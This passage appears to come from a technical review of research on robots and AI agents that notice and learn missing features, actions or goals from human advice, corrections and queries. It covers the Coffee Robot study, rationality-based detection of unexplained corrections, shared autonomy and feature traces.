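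| Chance of success on try t | Tries for a 99% chance of finding the action | Learning to act near-optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 44 | Polynomial time |
| 1/(t + 1) | 99 | Polynomial time |
| 1 − ln(t + 1)/ln(t + 2), roughly 1/(t ln t) | About 10³⁰ | Exponential time |
| 1/(t + 1)² | No number is enough | Impossible |

In the bottom row, which is Halpern and colleagues' own example, the probability of failure after t tries is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which falls towards one half but never reaches it. Knowing that exactly one action is missing, and how much reward it would bring, doesn't help the agent. When the sum does grow without limit, their algorithm learns near-optimal behaviour without knowing how many actions exist. It explores in each state until the accumulated chance of success is high enough.

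One could read the explore action as an open question to a person, such as "Is there anything else?" If each repetition is much less likely than the last to bring something to mind, the person may never mention what is missing, however often the system asks. A more specific question might work better. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a farmer who has never heard of fungus and harvests deformed barley. The farmer is unlikely to discover fungicide by planting more barley, but a neighbour who sees the crop can explain both the fungus and the remedy.

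### Advice that the robot misreads

That model covered single decisions. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends it to sequences of decisions. One of its test problems is Coffee Robot, in which a mobile robot buys coffee at a café and brings it to its owner, and gets wet if it rains and it has no umbrella. (This problem is unrelated to the robot arm and the laptop.) The problem has six two-valued variables: whether the user has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot is wet, where the robot is, and whether it has an umbrella. The robot has four actions: moving, buying coffee, delivering it and getting the umbrella. This gives 64 states and 256 state-action pairs.

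At the start, the robot knows one variable, whether the user has coffee, and one action, moving. It can't observe a variable or perform an action it isn't yet aware of.

A simulated expert knows the whole problem but not what the robot believes. To avoid constant interruption, it waits at least ten steps between pieces of advice. It gives advice only if the robot's results fall short of the best possible by more than a set tolerance, or if an episode has lasted more than 50 steps. If a better action was available in the last step, the expert then tells the robot what it was. That action may be one the robot doesn't know about, such as buying coffee, in which case the robot adds it to its list of actions.

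The words "in the last step" are ambiguous. The expert means the full state, including the weather, while the robot can only take them to mean the part it observed. Innes and Lascarides chose this ambiguity on purpose. A full description could bury the robot in unfamiliar variables, and a description limited to the variables it knows could be false. The robot therefore stores the advice in two forms:

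- *A cautious reading:* in at least one true state that matches what the robot observed, the suggested action was better. This remains true whatever the robot learns later.
- *A working reading:* the suggested action is better whenever the robot observes the same thing. The robot can follow this reading even against its own data, but gives it up if it leads to a contradiction.

Suppose the robot is in the office without an umbrella and has no variable for rain. The expert advises it to get the umbrella instead of moving on when the day is wet, and the reverse when the day is dry. The robot's observations are identical both times, so its working interpretations of the two pieces of advice contradict each other. Since the expert never errs, the two full states, s₁ and s₂, must have differed in something the robot doesn't represent. The robot asks, "Which variable had different values in those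 two states?" It is requesting an X for which s₁[X] ≠ s₂[X], where X can be any variable in the true problem.

The expert answers "whether it is raining". The robot drops the conflicting working readings, keeps the cautious ones and adds the variable. If several unknown variables differed, the expert needs to name only one, and later conflicts can reveal the rest. The robot's question is much easier to answer than "Is there anything else?" because it gives the expert two particular situations to compare.

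### Rewards that no function fits

The robot can also discover without advice that its reward function is missing a variable. In this model, the robot receives the same reward every time it enters a given state. Suppose the owner values a dry robot, but the robot's reward function contains only the variable "user has coffee". If the robot delivers coffee once while wet and once while dry, it receives two different rewards, and no function of that variable alone can produce both.

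The robot then asks which variable outside its reward function affects the reward, and the expert answers "whether the robot is wet". If the robot was already tracking that variable for another purpose, it learns only that the owner cares about it. This is a feature query triggered by a specific failure of the model. Innes and Lascarides prove that the learned reward function eventually matches the true one in every state the robot can reach with the actions it knows.

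### Adding a variable without starting again

For each action, the robot maintains a probabilistic model of which variables influence which. The variables that influence a given variable are its *parents*, and the robot has a belief about each possible set of them. When a new variable Z appears, the robot revises that belief as follows:

- If a parent set doesn't contain Z, its new probability is (1 − ρ) × its old probability.
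- If it contains Z, its new probability is ρ × the old probability of the same set without Z.

The constant ρ (rho) was 0.1 in the experiments. Suppose the robot thinks it 80 per cent likely that only the umbrella influences whether it gets wet, and 20 per cent likely that nothing does. After it hears about rain, those probabilities fall to 72 and 18 per cent, and the robot assigns 8 per cent to "umbrella and rain" and 2 per cent to "rain alone". The ratio is still 4 to 1 within the old pair and within the new one, as in reverse Bayesianism. Karni and Vierø left open how much probability the new hypotheses should receive, and ρ sets that amount. Its value reflects a preference for simple models rather than evidence about rain.

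The robot can't look up whether it was raining on past days, so it discards its old counts of what followed what. It keeps the old model's predictions, treating them as if they came from a few imaginary observations, and a constant sets how much weight these get relative to new data. A newly named action gets a fresh model because the robot has never tried it. The robot keeps its estimates of how good each state is until new experience corrects them.

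### The theorem and the missing umbrella

The main theorem shows that, in the long run, the robot's average shortfall from the best policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) settles within the expert's tolerance, whichever variables and actions the robot starts with. The theorem requires that the best policy always finishes an episode and depends on every variable, meaning that for each variable, there are two states that differ only in that variable and call for different actions. The result holds because the expert keeps giving advice as long as the shortfall exceeds the tolerance, and eventually that advice names a missing action or creates a conflict that exposes a missing variable. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

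In 50 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, the robot soon discovered the relevant actions and variables and converged on the best policy. A version that discarded its beliefs after every discovery also converged, but later. A larger problem, Factory, has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 state–action pairs. The agent must shape, paint and connect two parts to match the quality a customer demands. It begins with four actions and the single variable "connected". Over 20 runs of 10,000 steps each, it also converged on the best policy, and did so faster when it kept its old beliefs.

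Innes and Lascarides then varied the tolerance. When it was 0.5 instead of 0.1, the expert in Coffee Robot typically never revealed the umbrella, because the robot was delivering coffee well enough and staying dry would have added only a little reward, so the robot went on getting wet. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees only a result the expert will tolerate. The loss was small here, but the robot could not tell a complete model from an incomplete one that the expert had stopped correcting. Tolerance had a larger effect on how fast the agent learned in Factory, where there was more to discover.

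These experiments test noticing, asking and using the answer together, but the expert in them is a program that follows the theorem's assumptions.

### When the teacher is a person

Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work. Suppose a person compares two options correctly 95 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example with β = 3. If they compare the same two options ten times, they have about a 40 per cent chance of contradicting themselves at least once, even when the robot's variables are complete. The robot would treat each slip as a sign of a missing variable and ask what had changed. A helpful person might answer with something irrelevant, such as the day of the week. In the 2018 version of the model, updates can add such a variable but never remove it.

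Allowing for errors is the obvious repair, but it can remove the contradictions that show a learner its model is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that abandon their model of cause and effect only when they observe something that every model they consider possible had ruled out. For example, a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras has to revise his model when the number of cobras rises because people have begun to breed them. A noisily rational learner gives every choice a probability above zero, so no choice can contradict its model outright. To use contradictions, it needs a threshold, such as several repetitions of the same conflict, which requires more answers from the person.

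The same paper describes a tribe that performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. Because they have never seen a sunrise without the ritual, their model fits everything they have observed. A robot whose owner always sits behind the laptop is in the same position.

Noise in the rewards causes similar trouble. Without noise, inconsistent outcomes are strong evidence of a missing variable. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) shows this with language-model agents that play ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a player has to discover. The system groups its observations by type of object, action and context. If the same action has mixed effects within a group, and the game is deterministic, the system infers that a variable is missing and looks for a distinction that would separate the effects. The whole system raised GPT-5.5's score, which measures efficiency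 relative to human players, from 0.5 to 84.3 per cent. Removing the component that tracks uncertain and mixed effects lowered the score by about 20 points. These agents experiment rather than ask a person. A person who rates the same delivery differently on two days would also produce mixed outcomes, whether or not a variable is missing.

Innes and Lascarides also assume that the robot and the expert share a formal language, an assumption that later work has partly relaxed. In *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023), a teacher says "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly" to a robot that has no concept of almonds or gentleness. The robot can measure speed and force but has to learn which values count as gentle. The method still assumes that everything the teacher says is true. The system in *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*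 (2024) registers any unknown word as a new concept and creates empty collections for positive and negative examples of it. A robot that hears a new name therefore still has to learn what it means, and may have to learn the feature itself from a person's movements.

The expert must also know which variable is missing. To answer "Which variable differed?", a person may have to compare two moments hundreds of steps apart, and they may not know why they judged the two cases differently. Identifying the variable is even harder without a specific question. *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions For Natural Interactive Task Learning* (2021) describes a robot that could only repeat "I cannot do that" when its teacher asked it to explain. The teacher needed a reply that would help identify the missing concept.

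### Asking before changing anything

A robot that waits for a contradiction depends on a person to speak up. If its designers can list every feature in advance, it can ask before it acts. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a robot that has to turn off a switch across a room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows all these features and how its actions change them, but not which changes its user would accept. If it doesn't know whether it may change a feature, it treats that feature as off limits until the user permits the change.

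To avoid tedious questions, the robot first works out which features could matter. It plans the best route as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature, notes which features that route would change, and plans again with changes to combinations of those features forbidden. It continues until no new features appear. In the example, this leaves the carpet, one door and two boxes. The robot doesn't need to ask about a third box and another door because none of the best routes would change them.

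The robot may then ask a single question about a limited number of features, and chooses it by *minimax regret*. The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one. For each question, the robot finds the user preferences that would make this regret largest, and it picks the question whose worst case is mildest. Suppose a known safe route is worth 0, crossing the carpet is worth 10 and going through the door is worth 7, and the robot may ask about one feature:

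- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the door was free to change. The robot gets 0 when it could have had 7, a regret of 7.
- If it asks about the door, the worst case is that only the carpet was free to change. The regret is 10.

So it asks about the carpet. Unlike information gain, this criterion needs no probabilities for what the user wants. In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, the method matched an exhaustive search wherever the two were compared, and took much less computing time. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was greatest when there were many relevant features to choose from.

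The robot in that study already had one safe route and was looking for a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drop the assumption that a safe route is already known, and they also drop minimax regret. Their robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists, and it uses estimated probabilities to keep the number of questions low. In one example, two routes cross the same first carpet, and then each crosses a different second carpet. The user permits dirtying the shared carpet with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6. Asking about the shared carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when starting with the most promising single route, because a refusal on the shared carpet rules out both routes at once.

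Both of these robots can make up for a user's omissions only if the omitted feature is already on the list. The 2018 paper mentions a cat that may escape through an open door. If the robot has a feature for the door but none for the cat, it can ask whether it may leave the door open, and a user who has forgotten the cat may say yes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) addresses agents that are unaware of their side effects and relies on user feedback or changes to the environment.

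## Robot experiments on detecting that no known feature explains the person's input

The simulated expert in the previous section never made mistakes, so a single contradiction could reveal a missing variable. People who push on a real robot arm are less exact, and a robot that treated every clumsy push as evidence of a missing variable would often raise false alarms. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), the robot estimates how well its known features can explain a push, and the worse they explain it, the less it learns from that push. Two years later, Bobu and colleagues extended the idea to full demonstrations.

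### Estimating β along with the weights

The signal is the rationality parameter β. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards from demonstrations still require designers to fix β in advance. A robot with a fixed β can respond to odd behaviour only by changing its weights. In the 2020 paper, the robot treats β as unknown and keeps a belief about every combination of weights and β:

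new belief(w, β) ∝ P(demonstration | w, β) × old belief(w, β)

The experiments used 19 settings of the weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. The robot worked out how probable a demonstration was by comparing it with 1,500 sample paths.

Suppose a demonstration looks mediocre under all 19 settings. Under a high β, only paths close to the best one are likely, so this demonstration gets a tiny probability. At the lowest β, all 1,500 paths are about equally likely, so it gets a probability of roughly 1 in 1,500. That is higher, so the robot's belief shifts towards the low β. The weights hardly affect the prediction at such a low β, so the robot can't tell which setting is right. A missing feature therefore tends to produce a low β and a belief spread over all the weights, whereas a good demonstration of a known feature produces a high β and a belief concentrated on one setting.

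Bobu and colleagues suggest raising a flag when the most probable β is below a threshold for every setting of the weights. A robot working alongside someone could then stop and ask for clarification. They do not test this option.

### Four tests with demonstrations

Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm holding a cup of coffee from a high shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's features were efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers told people what to aim for and so knew in each case whether the robot had the relevant feature.

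| Assigned goal | On the robot's list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β, with belief spread over all the weights |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No, but it overlapped with laptop distance | Some demonstrations gave a high β for laptop distance |
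| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes, but hard to demonstrate | One demonstration gave no clear answer; all 12 together identified the feature |

The first two results are what the method predicts, but the laptop result shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. A single good demonstration put the most probable β at about 100. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, including two that came too close to the laptop, the most probable β fell to about 1, although the robot was more certain of the right weights. With a threshold of 10, the robot would have wrongly concluded that it was missing a feature it already knew.

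In the third test, the robot did not notice that a feature was missing when some people's paths avoided their body and also stayed well clear of the laptop. It concluded with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop, the same error as in the earlier calculation with the elbow and the laptop. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, so β was low, indicating that a feature was missing. Combining all 12 demonstrations made the robot less confident in the laptop explanation, but it still somewhat favored that explanation over the others.

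More demonstrations help only if some of them distinguish between the possible explanations of the person's input. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person move objects while the robot repeats the same motion, so that only the moved object can explain the change. In one simulated scene, the laptop that mattered stood beside an irrelevant cup. None of the models identified the laptop as the cause from the robot's movements, but one did when the laptop was moved. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, and the system doesn't decide when it needs such an edit.

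The table test produced the opposite error. The robot scored closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it along the whole path. The best path under that rule drops straight to the table and then skims just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot treated their input as careless. They were arguably demonstrating a slightly different feature from the one in the robot's code. A low β can therefore result from a badly defined feature, as well as from a missing feature or a careless person.

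### Judging a single push

A correction gives the robot much less to go on than a full demonstration, and the robot has to interpret it while moving. Updating a belief over every combination of weights and β would take too long, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately from the weights. They assume that a person first decides how the features should change and then looks for the gentlest push that will do it. The robot works out what that gentlest push would have been and compares it with the real one:

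β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

- *u* is the person's push, expressed as a force on each joint, and |u|² measures its effort.
- *u\** is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount.
- *k* is the number of joints the person can affect, which is 7 for this arm.
- *λ* (lambda) says how strongly the model assumes people avoid effort.

The formula comes from maximising the probability of the observed push. Under the model, this probability is proportional to β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ × gap), where the gap is the wasted effort, |u|² − |u*|². A larger β raises the first factor and lowers the second, and their product is largest at β = k/(2λ × gap).

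In an example with invented numbers, k = 7, λ = 1, and the robot knows only about distance from the table. Someone pushes the arm almost straight down with an effort of 7.25, when a push of 6.75 would have lowered it just as far, so the gap is 0.5 and β is 7. Someone else pushes just as hard but mostly sideways, away from their body. The arm dips slightly, and a downward push of 0.25 would have produced the same dip, so the gap is 7 and β is 0.5. If the second person cared about distance from the table, they wasted nearly all their effort, so they probably cared about something else.

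The formula is less sensitive to gentle pushes. The gap can't be larger than the effort of the push, so a nudge with an effort of 0.5 gets a β of at least 7, whatever its direction. A nudge barely changes the features, which limits the harm, but someone who corrects the robot gently gives it no warning that a feature is missing.

To check the β estimates on real pushes, the researchers recruited 12 more people. Each person pushed the robot once during a run to change the cup's height above the table, its distance from their body or its angle. The robot didn't learn from these pushes. The researchers later calculated β as if the robot had known only some of the features, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another. The estimates were significantly higher when the known features explained the push (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The test's 521 degrees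 of freedom reflect the large number of estimates, which all came from 12 people.

Unexplained pushes gave values close to zero. Explained pushes had a higher average but varied widely, because some people corrected the arm more skilfully than others. The test is therefore less reliable for a single push than for an average over many. Bobu and colleagues compare the averages and don't report how often a threshold would miss a gap or raise a false alarm.

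Adding features to the robot's list makes it harder to detect that one is missing. With one feature, a person can push seven joints in many ways that lower the cup by the same amount, so the robot can detect a push that takes more effort than necessary. With seven independent features tested together, there is usually no nearby alternative that changes all of them in the same way. The gap between the person's effort and the least effort needed then shrinks to zero, and β becomes infinite, whatever the person meant. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by calculating β for one feature at a time, because people often change several features by accident. But a push might still match a feature by chance, and each added feature creates another opportunity for this. Bobu and colleagues warn that in richer hypothesis spaces, some hypothesis will explain almost any single input, and these chance matches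 are one way that can happen.

### Learning less from an unexplained push

A push that no known feature explains usually changes the known features as well, and in the recorded data these changes were large enough to teach the robot something wrong. For example, a person who pushes the arm away from their body may also lower it, and an ordinary learner then infers that the person wants the cup near the table.

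Bobu and colleagues' robot uses the recorded pushes as a reference to convert β into a probability that the push concerned a known feature. It then scales its usual change in the weights according to that probability, from no change at 0 to the full change at 1.

Twelve people tested the new method on a real robot arm. The two-by-two study compared it with a fixed β, on features the robot knew and features it did not. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants first watched the faulty path and then the path they were supposed to teach. They used both methods without being told how either worked.

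The researchers measured *regret*, here the difference between the feature values of the robot's path and those of the path participants were teaching. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, regret was significantly lower with the new method (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method; for example, they had to undo their own corrections less often. But they didn't feel that the robot understood them or completed the task any better.

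That last result makes sense, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold it upright. It only avoids learning something false about the table. It doesn't tell the person that it couldn't explain their push, or ask any questions. In terms of the three steps, the study tests noticing and a cautious response. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same recorded pushes and user study, so they count as one set of evidence about corrections. The 2020 paper adds the demonstrations.

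### Shared control when the goal is unknown

In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot arm while the robot guesses their goal and helps them reach it. If the goal isn't on the robot's list, the help can become an obstacle. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, calculate a separate β for each goal on the list:

β = t × k / (2 × extra cost)

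t is the number of time steps so far, and k is again the number of ways the arm can move. The *extra cost* is how much worse the person's path is than the best path to that goal, assuming they take the best route from where they are now. Multiplying by t stops the estimate from falling only because small errors add up over time. The person gets 1/β of the control, or all of it if β is below 1.

With t = 10 and k = 7, an extra cost of 5 gives β = 7 and leaves the person with about 14 per cent of the control. An extra cost of 70 gives β = 0.5 and leaves the person with full control. These numbers are illustrative, and the experiments added a constant to the extra cost. If β is low for every goal on its list, the robot infers that the person wants something else.

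Zurek and colleagues show why a robot can't use its belief about the goals to detect that no known goal explains the person's input. Suppose the person's movements have a probability of one in a million under goal A and one in a billion under goal B. Both goals explain the movements terribly, but the probabilities of the two goals must add up to one, so the robot assigns A a probability of 99.9 per cent. In a test with an expert's path to an unknown goal, the belief in one wrong goal quickly approached 100 per cent. A system that shared control according to that belief would have left the person with no control. In the same test, the β for every known goal stayed low enough to leave the person in full control.

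Eleven people, most of them with a technical background, then steered a simulated arm from a keyboard. They had to reach a known goal, reach an unknown goal and pour from a cup, a skill the robot hadn't learned. On the two unknown tasks, the new method required less effort and produced fewer errors than standard assistance, which pulled the arm towards a wrong goal. The new method performed about as well as no assistance on these tasks, because the robot left control to the person. On the known goal, it performed about as well as standard assistance.

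Smoothness of motion was a misleading measure in the pouring task. Standard assistance produced smoother motion than the other methods, apparently because it carried the arm to the wrong place and prevented people from pouring at all.

This system also learns the new goal. In the test with the expert, low estimates led the robot to ask for demonstrations. In the user study, every participant gave five demonstrations of each unknown task at a set point in the schedule, so the study didn't test whether the robot would ask at the right moment. After learning, the robot reduced people's effort on both tasks compared with no assistance, but accuracy on the simple goal did not improve. The robot asks only for a demonstration, so the person has to work out how to demonstrate what the robot is missing.

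Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very erratic operator pursuing a known goal could look like someone pursuing a new goal. The robot would then withdraw its help from a person who may need it more than most.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that tries to fill gaps in the robot's list of goals without asking the person. A language model uses a description of the scene and the history of goals the person has completed or rejected to repeatedly propose new ones, such as cleaning a plate once the person has picked up a sponge. If the person's steering fits none of the proposed goals, the robot returns full control to them. In a study with 12 people, the system reduced the time they spent steering and increased their satisfaction. A changing list is more likely to include the right goal, but a longer list also gives the robot more chances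 to find a wrong goal that fits.

A robot that asks questions would need access to its own estimate of what the person wants. *GUIDER* (2026) observes that shared-control systems often build this estimate into the assistance instead of making it available to other software. In those systems, a component that chose questions could not use the estimate.

### A missing feature or a feature in the wrong place

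A low β doesn't always mean that the robot needs a new feature. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues consider a robot that learned to avoid a laptop in one position, but the laptop has since moved. When the person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, the robot's feature values don't change there, so β is low. Earlier methods would treat this as a missing feature and ask the person to teach a new one. If the robot learned a new feature every time someone rearranged the table, it would accumulate features and could learn false correlations.

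Lourenço and colleagues add a second test. The robot shifts the original and corrected paths back by the distance the laptop has moved, as if the laptop were still in its old position. It then recalculates β for each known feature. If a feature now explains the push, that feature belongs to the laptop, and the robot moves it to the laptop's new position. If none does, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks for demonstrations.

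In the simulation, the table held a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both learned features measured zero before and after the push. With the paths shifted back, the laptop feature, which acts as a penalty, fell from 20.13 to 18.6 while the vase feature stayed at zero, so the robot correctly attributed the push to the laptop.

The simulation demonstrates the method on one case, with pushes applied by a computer cursor. No feature is truly missing in it, so it doesn't test the branch in which the robot asks. The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time and that someone has chosen a threshold for β beforehand. If the robot doesn't know which object moved, it has to try several possible shifts. Lourenço and colleagues propose letting the robot ask the person when it can't tell which feature to correct, but leave this for later work.

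### Human error or missing information

No robot study described so far can reliably distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave, because either one lowers β. Bobu and colleagues state this limitation, and Lourenço and colleagues list it as an open problem.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem in medical records. In their example, doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the records don't include blood pressure. A standard learner concludes that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly 25 per cent of the time. The records are equally consistent with doctors never making a mistake. Choosing between these explanations depends on whether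 one trusts the doctors or the records more, and Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors.

The method first learns the reward function that best explains the records as they stand. It then keeps that function fixed and looks for the smallest patient-specific adjustments that would make the doctors' decisions look close to optimal. The total size of these adjustments indicates how much information could be missing. An adjustment can explain several decisions about one patient but counts only once, so assuming a lasting hidden cause adds less to the total than assuming a series of unrelated ones.

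Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer-treatment simulator and intensive care records. The adjustments grew with the amount of missing information and helped separate cases with different hidden causes. The method doesn't recover the missing information, and it can't prove that the doctors were right. Applying the same approach to a robot would require someone to decide in advance that the person's pushes were deliberate.

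Merker and colleagues look at each feature separately and treat wide variation across a person's demonstrations as a sign that the person taught that feature poorly. In their later paper, they assume a list of candidate features is available, so this diagnosis applies to features the robot already has.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) does not use β. Its robot starts with a bounded set of possible parameter values and narrows it as the person gives corrections. The paper proves that if no acceptable value lies inside the initial set, the process converges to the set's edge. If the robot's final estimate is very close to the edge, it therefore reports that the initial set was likely misspecified and stops. This test does not identify what the person wanted.

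### What experiments with assigned goals can show

Researchers can evaluate a detector only if they know when a feature is missing. They can know this by assigning people a goal and then hiding a feature from the robot, which also lets them compare how the robot interprets the same push with and without that feature. The studies by Bobu, Zurek and their colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a person's input can signal a missing feature, and that a robot that responds to this signal can avoid some harm.

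These experiments provide much weaker evidence about use at home. In the user study on corrections, participants saw the exact path they were supposed to teach, and each task concerned one feature. A person at home may want to protect both the laptop and their elbow with a single push, which the robot's features would then partly explain. They may also put up with a small annoyance and not push at all. The researchers had already programmed the missing features, such as distance from the body, and then withheld them. Wishes that nobody has thought to measure may be harder to detect. Each study had about a dozen participants, most of them young people with technical backgrounds from a university community.

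These experiments also can't show how useful a detector's alarms would be in daily life, because that depends on how often features are missing. In the study of corrections, the robot lacked the relevant feature in half of the tasks, and its initial estimate was a 50 per cent chance that its known features explained a push. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of the pushes that concern a missing feature and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. If half of all pushes concern a missing feature, 80 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only 5 per cent of pushes do, about 17 per cent of its alarms are correct, and a robot that asked a question after every alarm would ask nearly five unnecessary questions for each useful one.

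## Robot experiments on asking for a missing feature and learning it

A false alarm matters less if the robot's question takes only a few seconds to answer. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three types of question that a robot can put to the person teaching it:

- In a *label query*, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it did the task correctly.
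- In a *demonstration query*, it moves its arm to a new starting position and asks the person to show the task from there.
- In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the tilt of a bottle matters.

### What people ask, and what they can answer

To find out which type of query comes naturally to people, Cakmak and Thomaz had 12 participants learn four tasks from videos. Coloured shapes and bins stood in for everyday jobs such as making a sandwich. Participants could ask an experimenter as many questions as they liked before and while doing the tasks themselves, and they asked about 41 each. Of these, 82 per cent were feature queries, 14 per cent label queries and 4 per cent demonstration queries.

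Nine out of ten feature queries tested a specific guess, such as "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" The rest were open, such as "How far do I lower it?" People also used their hands to show what they meant, for example by holding the block in several ways when asking about the grip. But the researchers had told them not to ask what the tasks were for, reasoning that nobody could explain this to a robot. That excluded a useful type of question. In the coffee scene, a robot that asked "Why did you move the cup?" could learn about the person's elbow even if it had never considered it.

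In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. The robot then asked two questions about each skill.

| Type of question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Ranked smartest by | Ranked easiest by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 people | 10 people |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 people | 3 people |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 people | 5 people |

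The ranking for smartness was statistically significant, but the ranking for ease was not. A few people did not understand the feature queries at first. Excluding those people, answers took 4.1 seconds on average. Each type of question always went with the same skill, so differences between the skills may have affected the results slightly.

The researchers wrote all the robot's questions in advance, so the experiment tests whether people can answer such questions but not whether a robot can tell when to ask them. It also shows that answers can leave out relevant information. Most people replied with a plain yes or no, and some did not trust the robot to understand more than that. One person said yes to a way of pouring cereal and later wrote in the questionnaire that it would only work with a full box. The robot had not asked how full the box was, and it never learned that this mattered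 to the person.

A feature query is usually about a feature the robot already has. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (2023) describes the general method, in which the robot asks how useful one of its features is and adjusts that feature's weight. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) points out that people can't say whether a feature is relevant if it means nothing to them. Its robot instead asks a few intuitive questions about the concept it is learning and uses the answers to decide how to simplify its raw measurements.

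### Asking why one option is better

Preference queries don't reveal a person's reasons. In 2018, Basu, Singhal and Dragan added feature queries to comparisons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues asked people to compare two options as a whole, compare them on each feature, and describe in their own words which features mattered.

The method assumes that any feature the person doesn't mention is irrelevant to that choice. Suppose someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B and mentions only colour. The learner creates an extra training example in which A and B have swapped weights, and assumes that the person would still prefer A. If the mushrooms have six features and the person mentions two, a single answer can produce 15 extra examples, one for each way to swap some or all of the other four. These examples make good descriptions very informative, but they also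 make omissions more harmful. If the person forgot to mention one feature that did matter, eight of the 15 examples would swap it and might teach the learner something false.

In simulations with mushrooms, the combined method learned accurate reward functions from fewer comparisons than the alternatives, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better than comparisons alone on a flight-booking task with descriptions that real people wrote. GPT-4 converted each description into yes-or-no marks for eight listed features, such as price and number of stops, so the learner could not have recorded a request for something outside the list, such as more legroom.

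Peng and colleagues also tested the questions on 36 people, in three groups of 12. Each person answered 30 questions, using preferences that the researchers had assigned. The combined questions again led to more accurate reward functions. People who compared both the mushrooms and their individual features found the task harder and more frustrating, and took longer, than people who only compared mushrooms. People who did all this and also wrote descriptions reported no significant increase in difficulty or frustration, and did not take significantly longer. It is odd that the task seemed easier with descriptions added, and with only 12 people in each group, the difference may be partly due to chance.

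These questions help a robot choose among its existing features. If the feature the person cares about is missing, further answers can make the robot perform worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) simulated 500 people who each gave one demonstration and then answered ten preference queries. A robot that knew only two of the three relevant features performed worse as it received more answers, because it interpreted them in terms of the two features it knew.

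### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method, FERL, that lets a robot ask for a new feature. When a person pushes the robot's arm, the robot estimates β for the push. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. Otherwise, it pauses and asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

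The person answers with *feature traces*, which are movements from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, they put the robot's hand above the laptop and guide it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. A trace doesn't have to be a good way of doing the task, so it can show the robot places that a demonstration would avoid, such as the space directly above the laptop.

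People are bad at giving exact values, such as "closeness is 0.7 here", so the robot uses only the order of the positions along each trace. A trace with 39 recorded positions, the average in one experiment, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs in which the earlier position should have the higher value. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs. The robot trains a small neural network, φ, to assign a value to every position. For a pair with positions s and s′, the network's values imply a probability that the feature is stronger at s:

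P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

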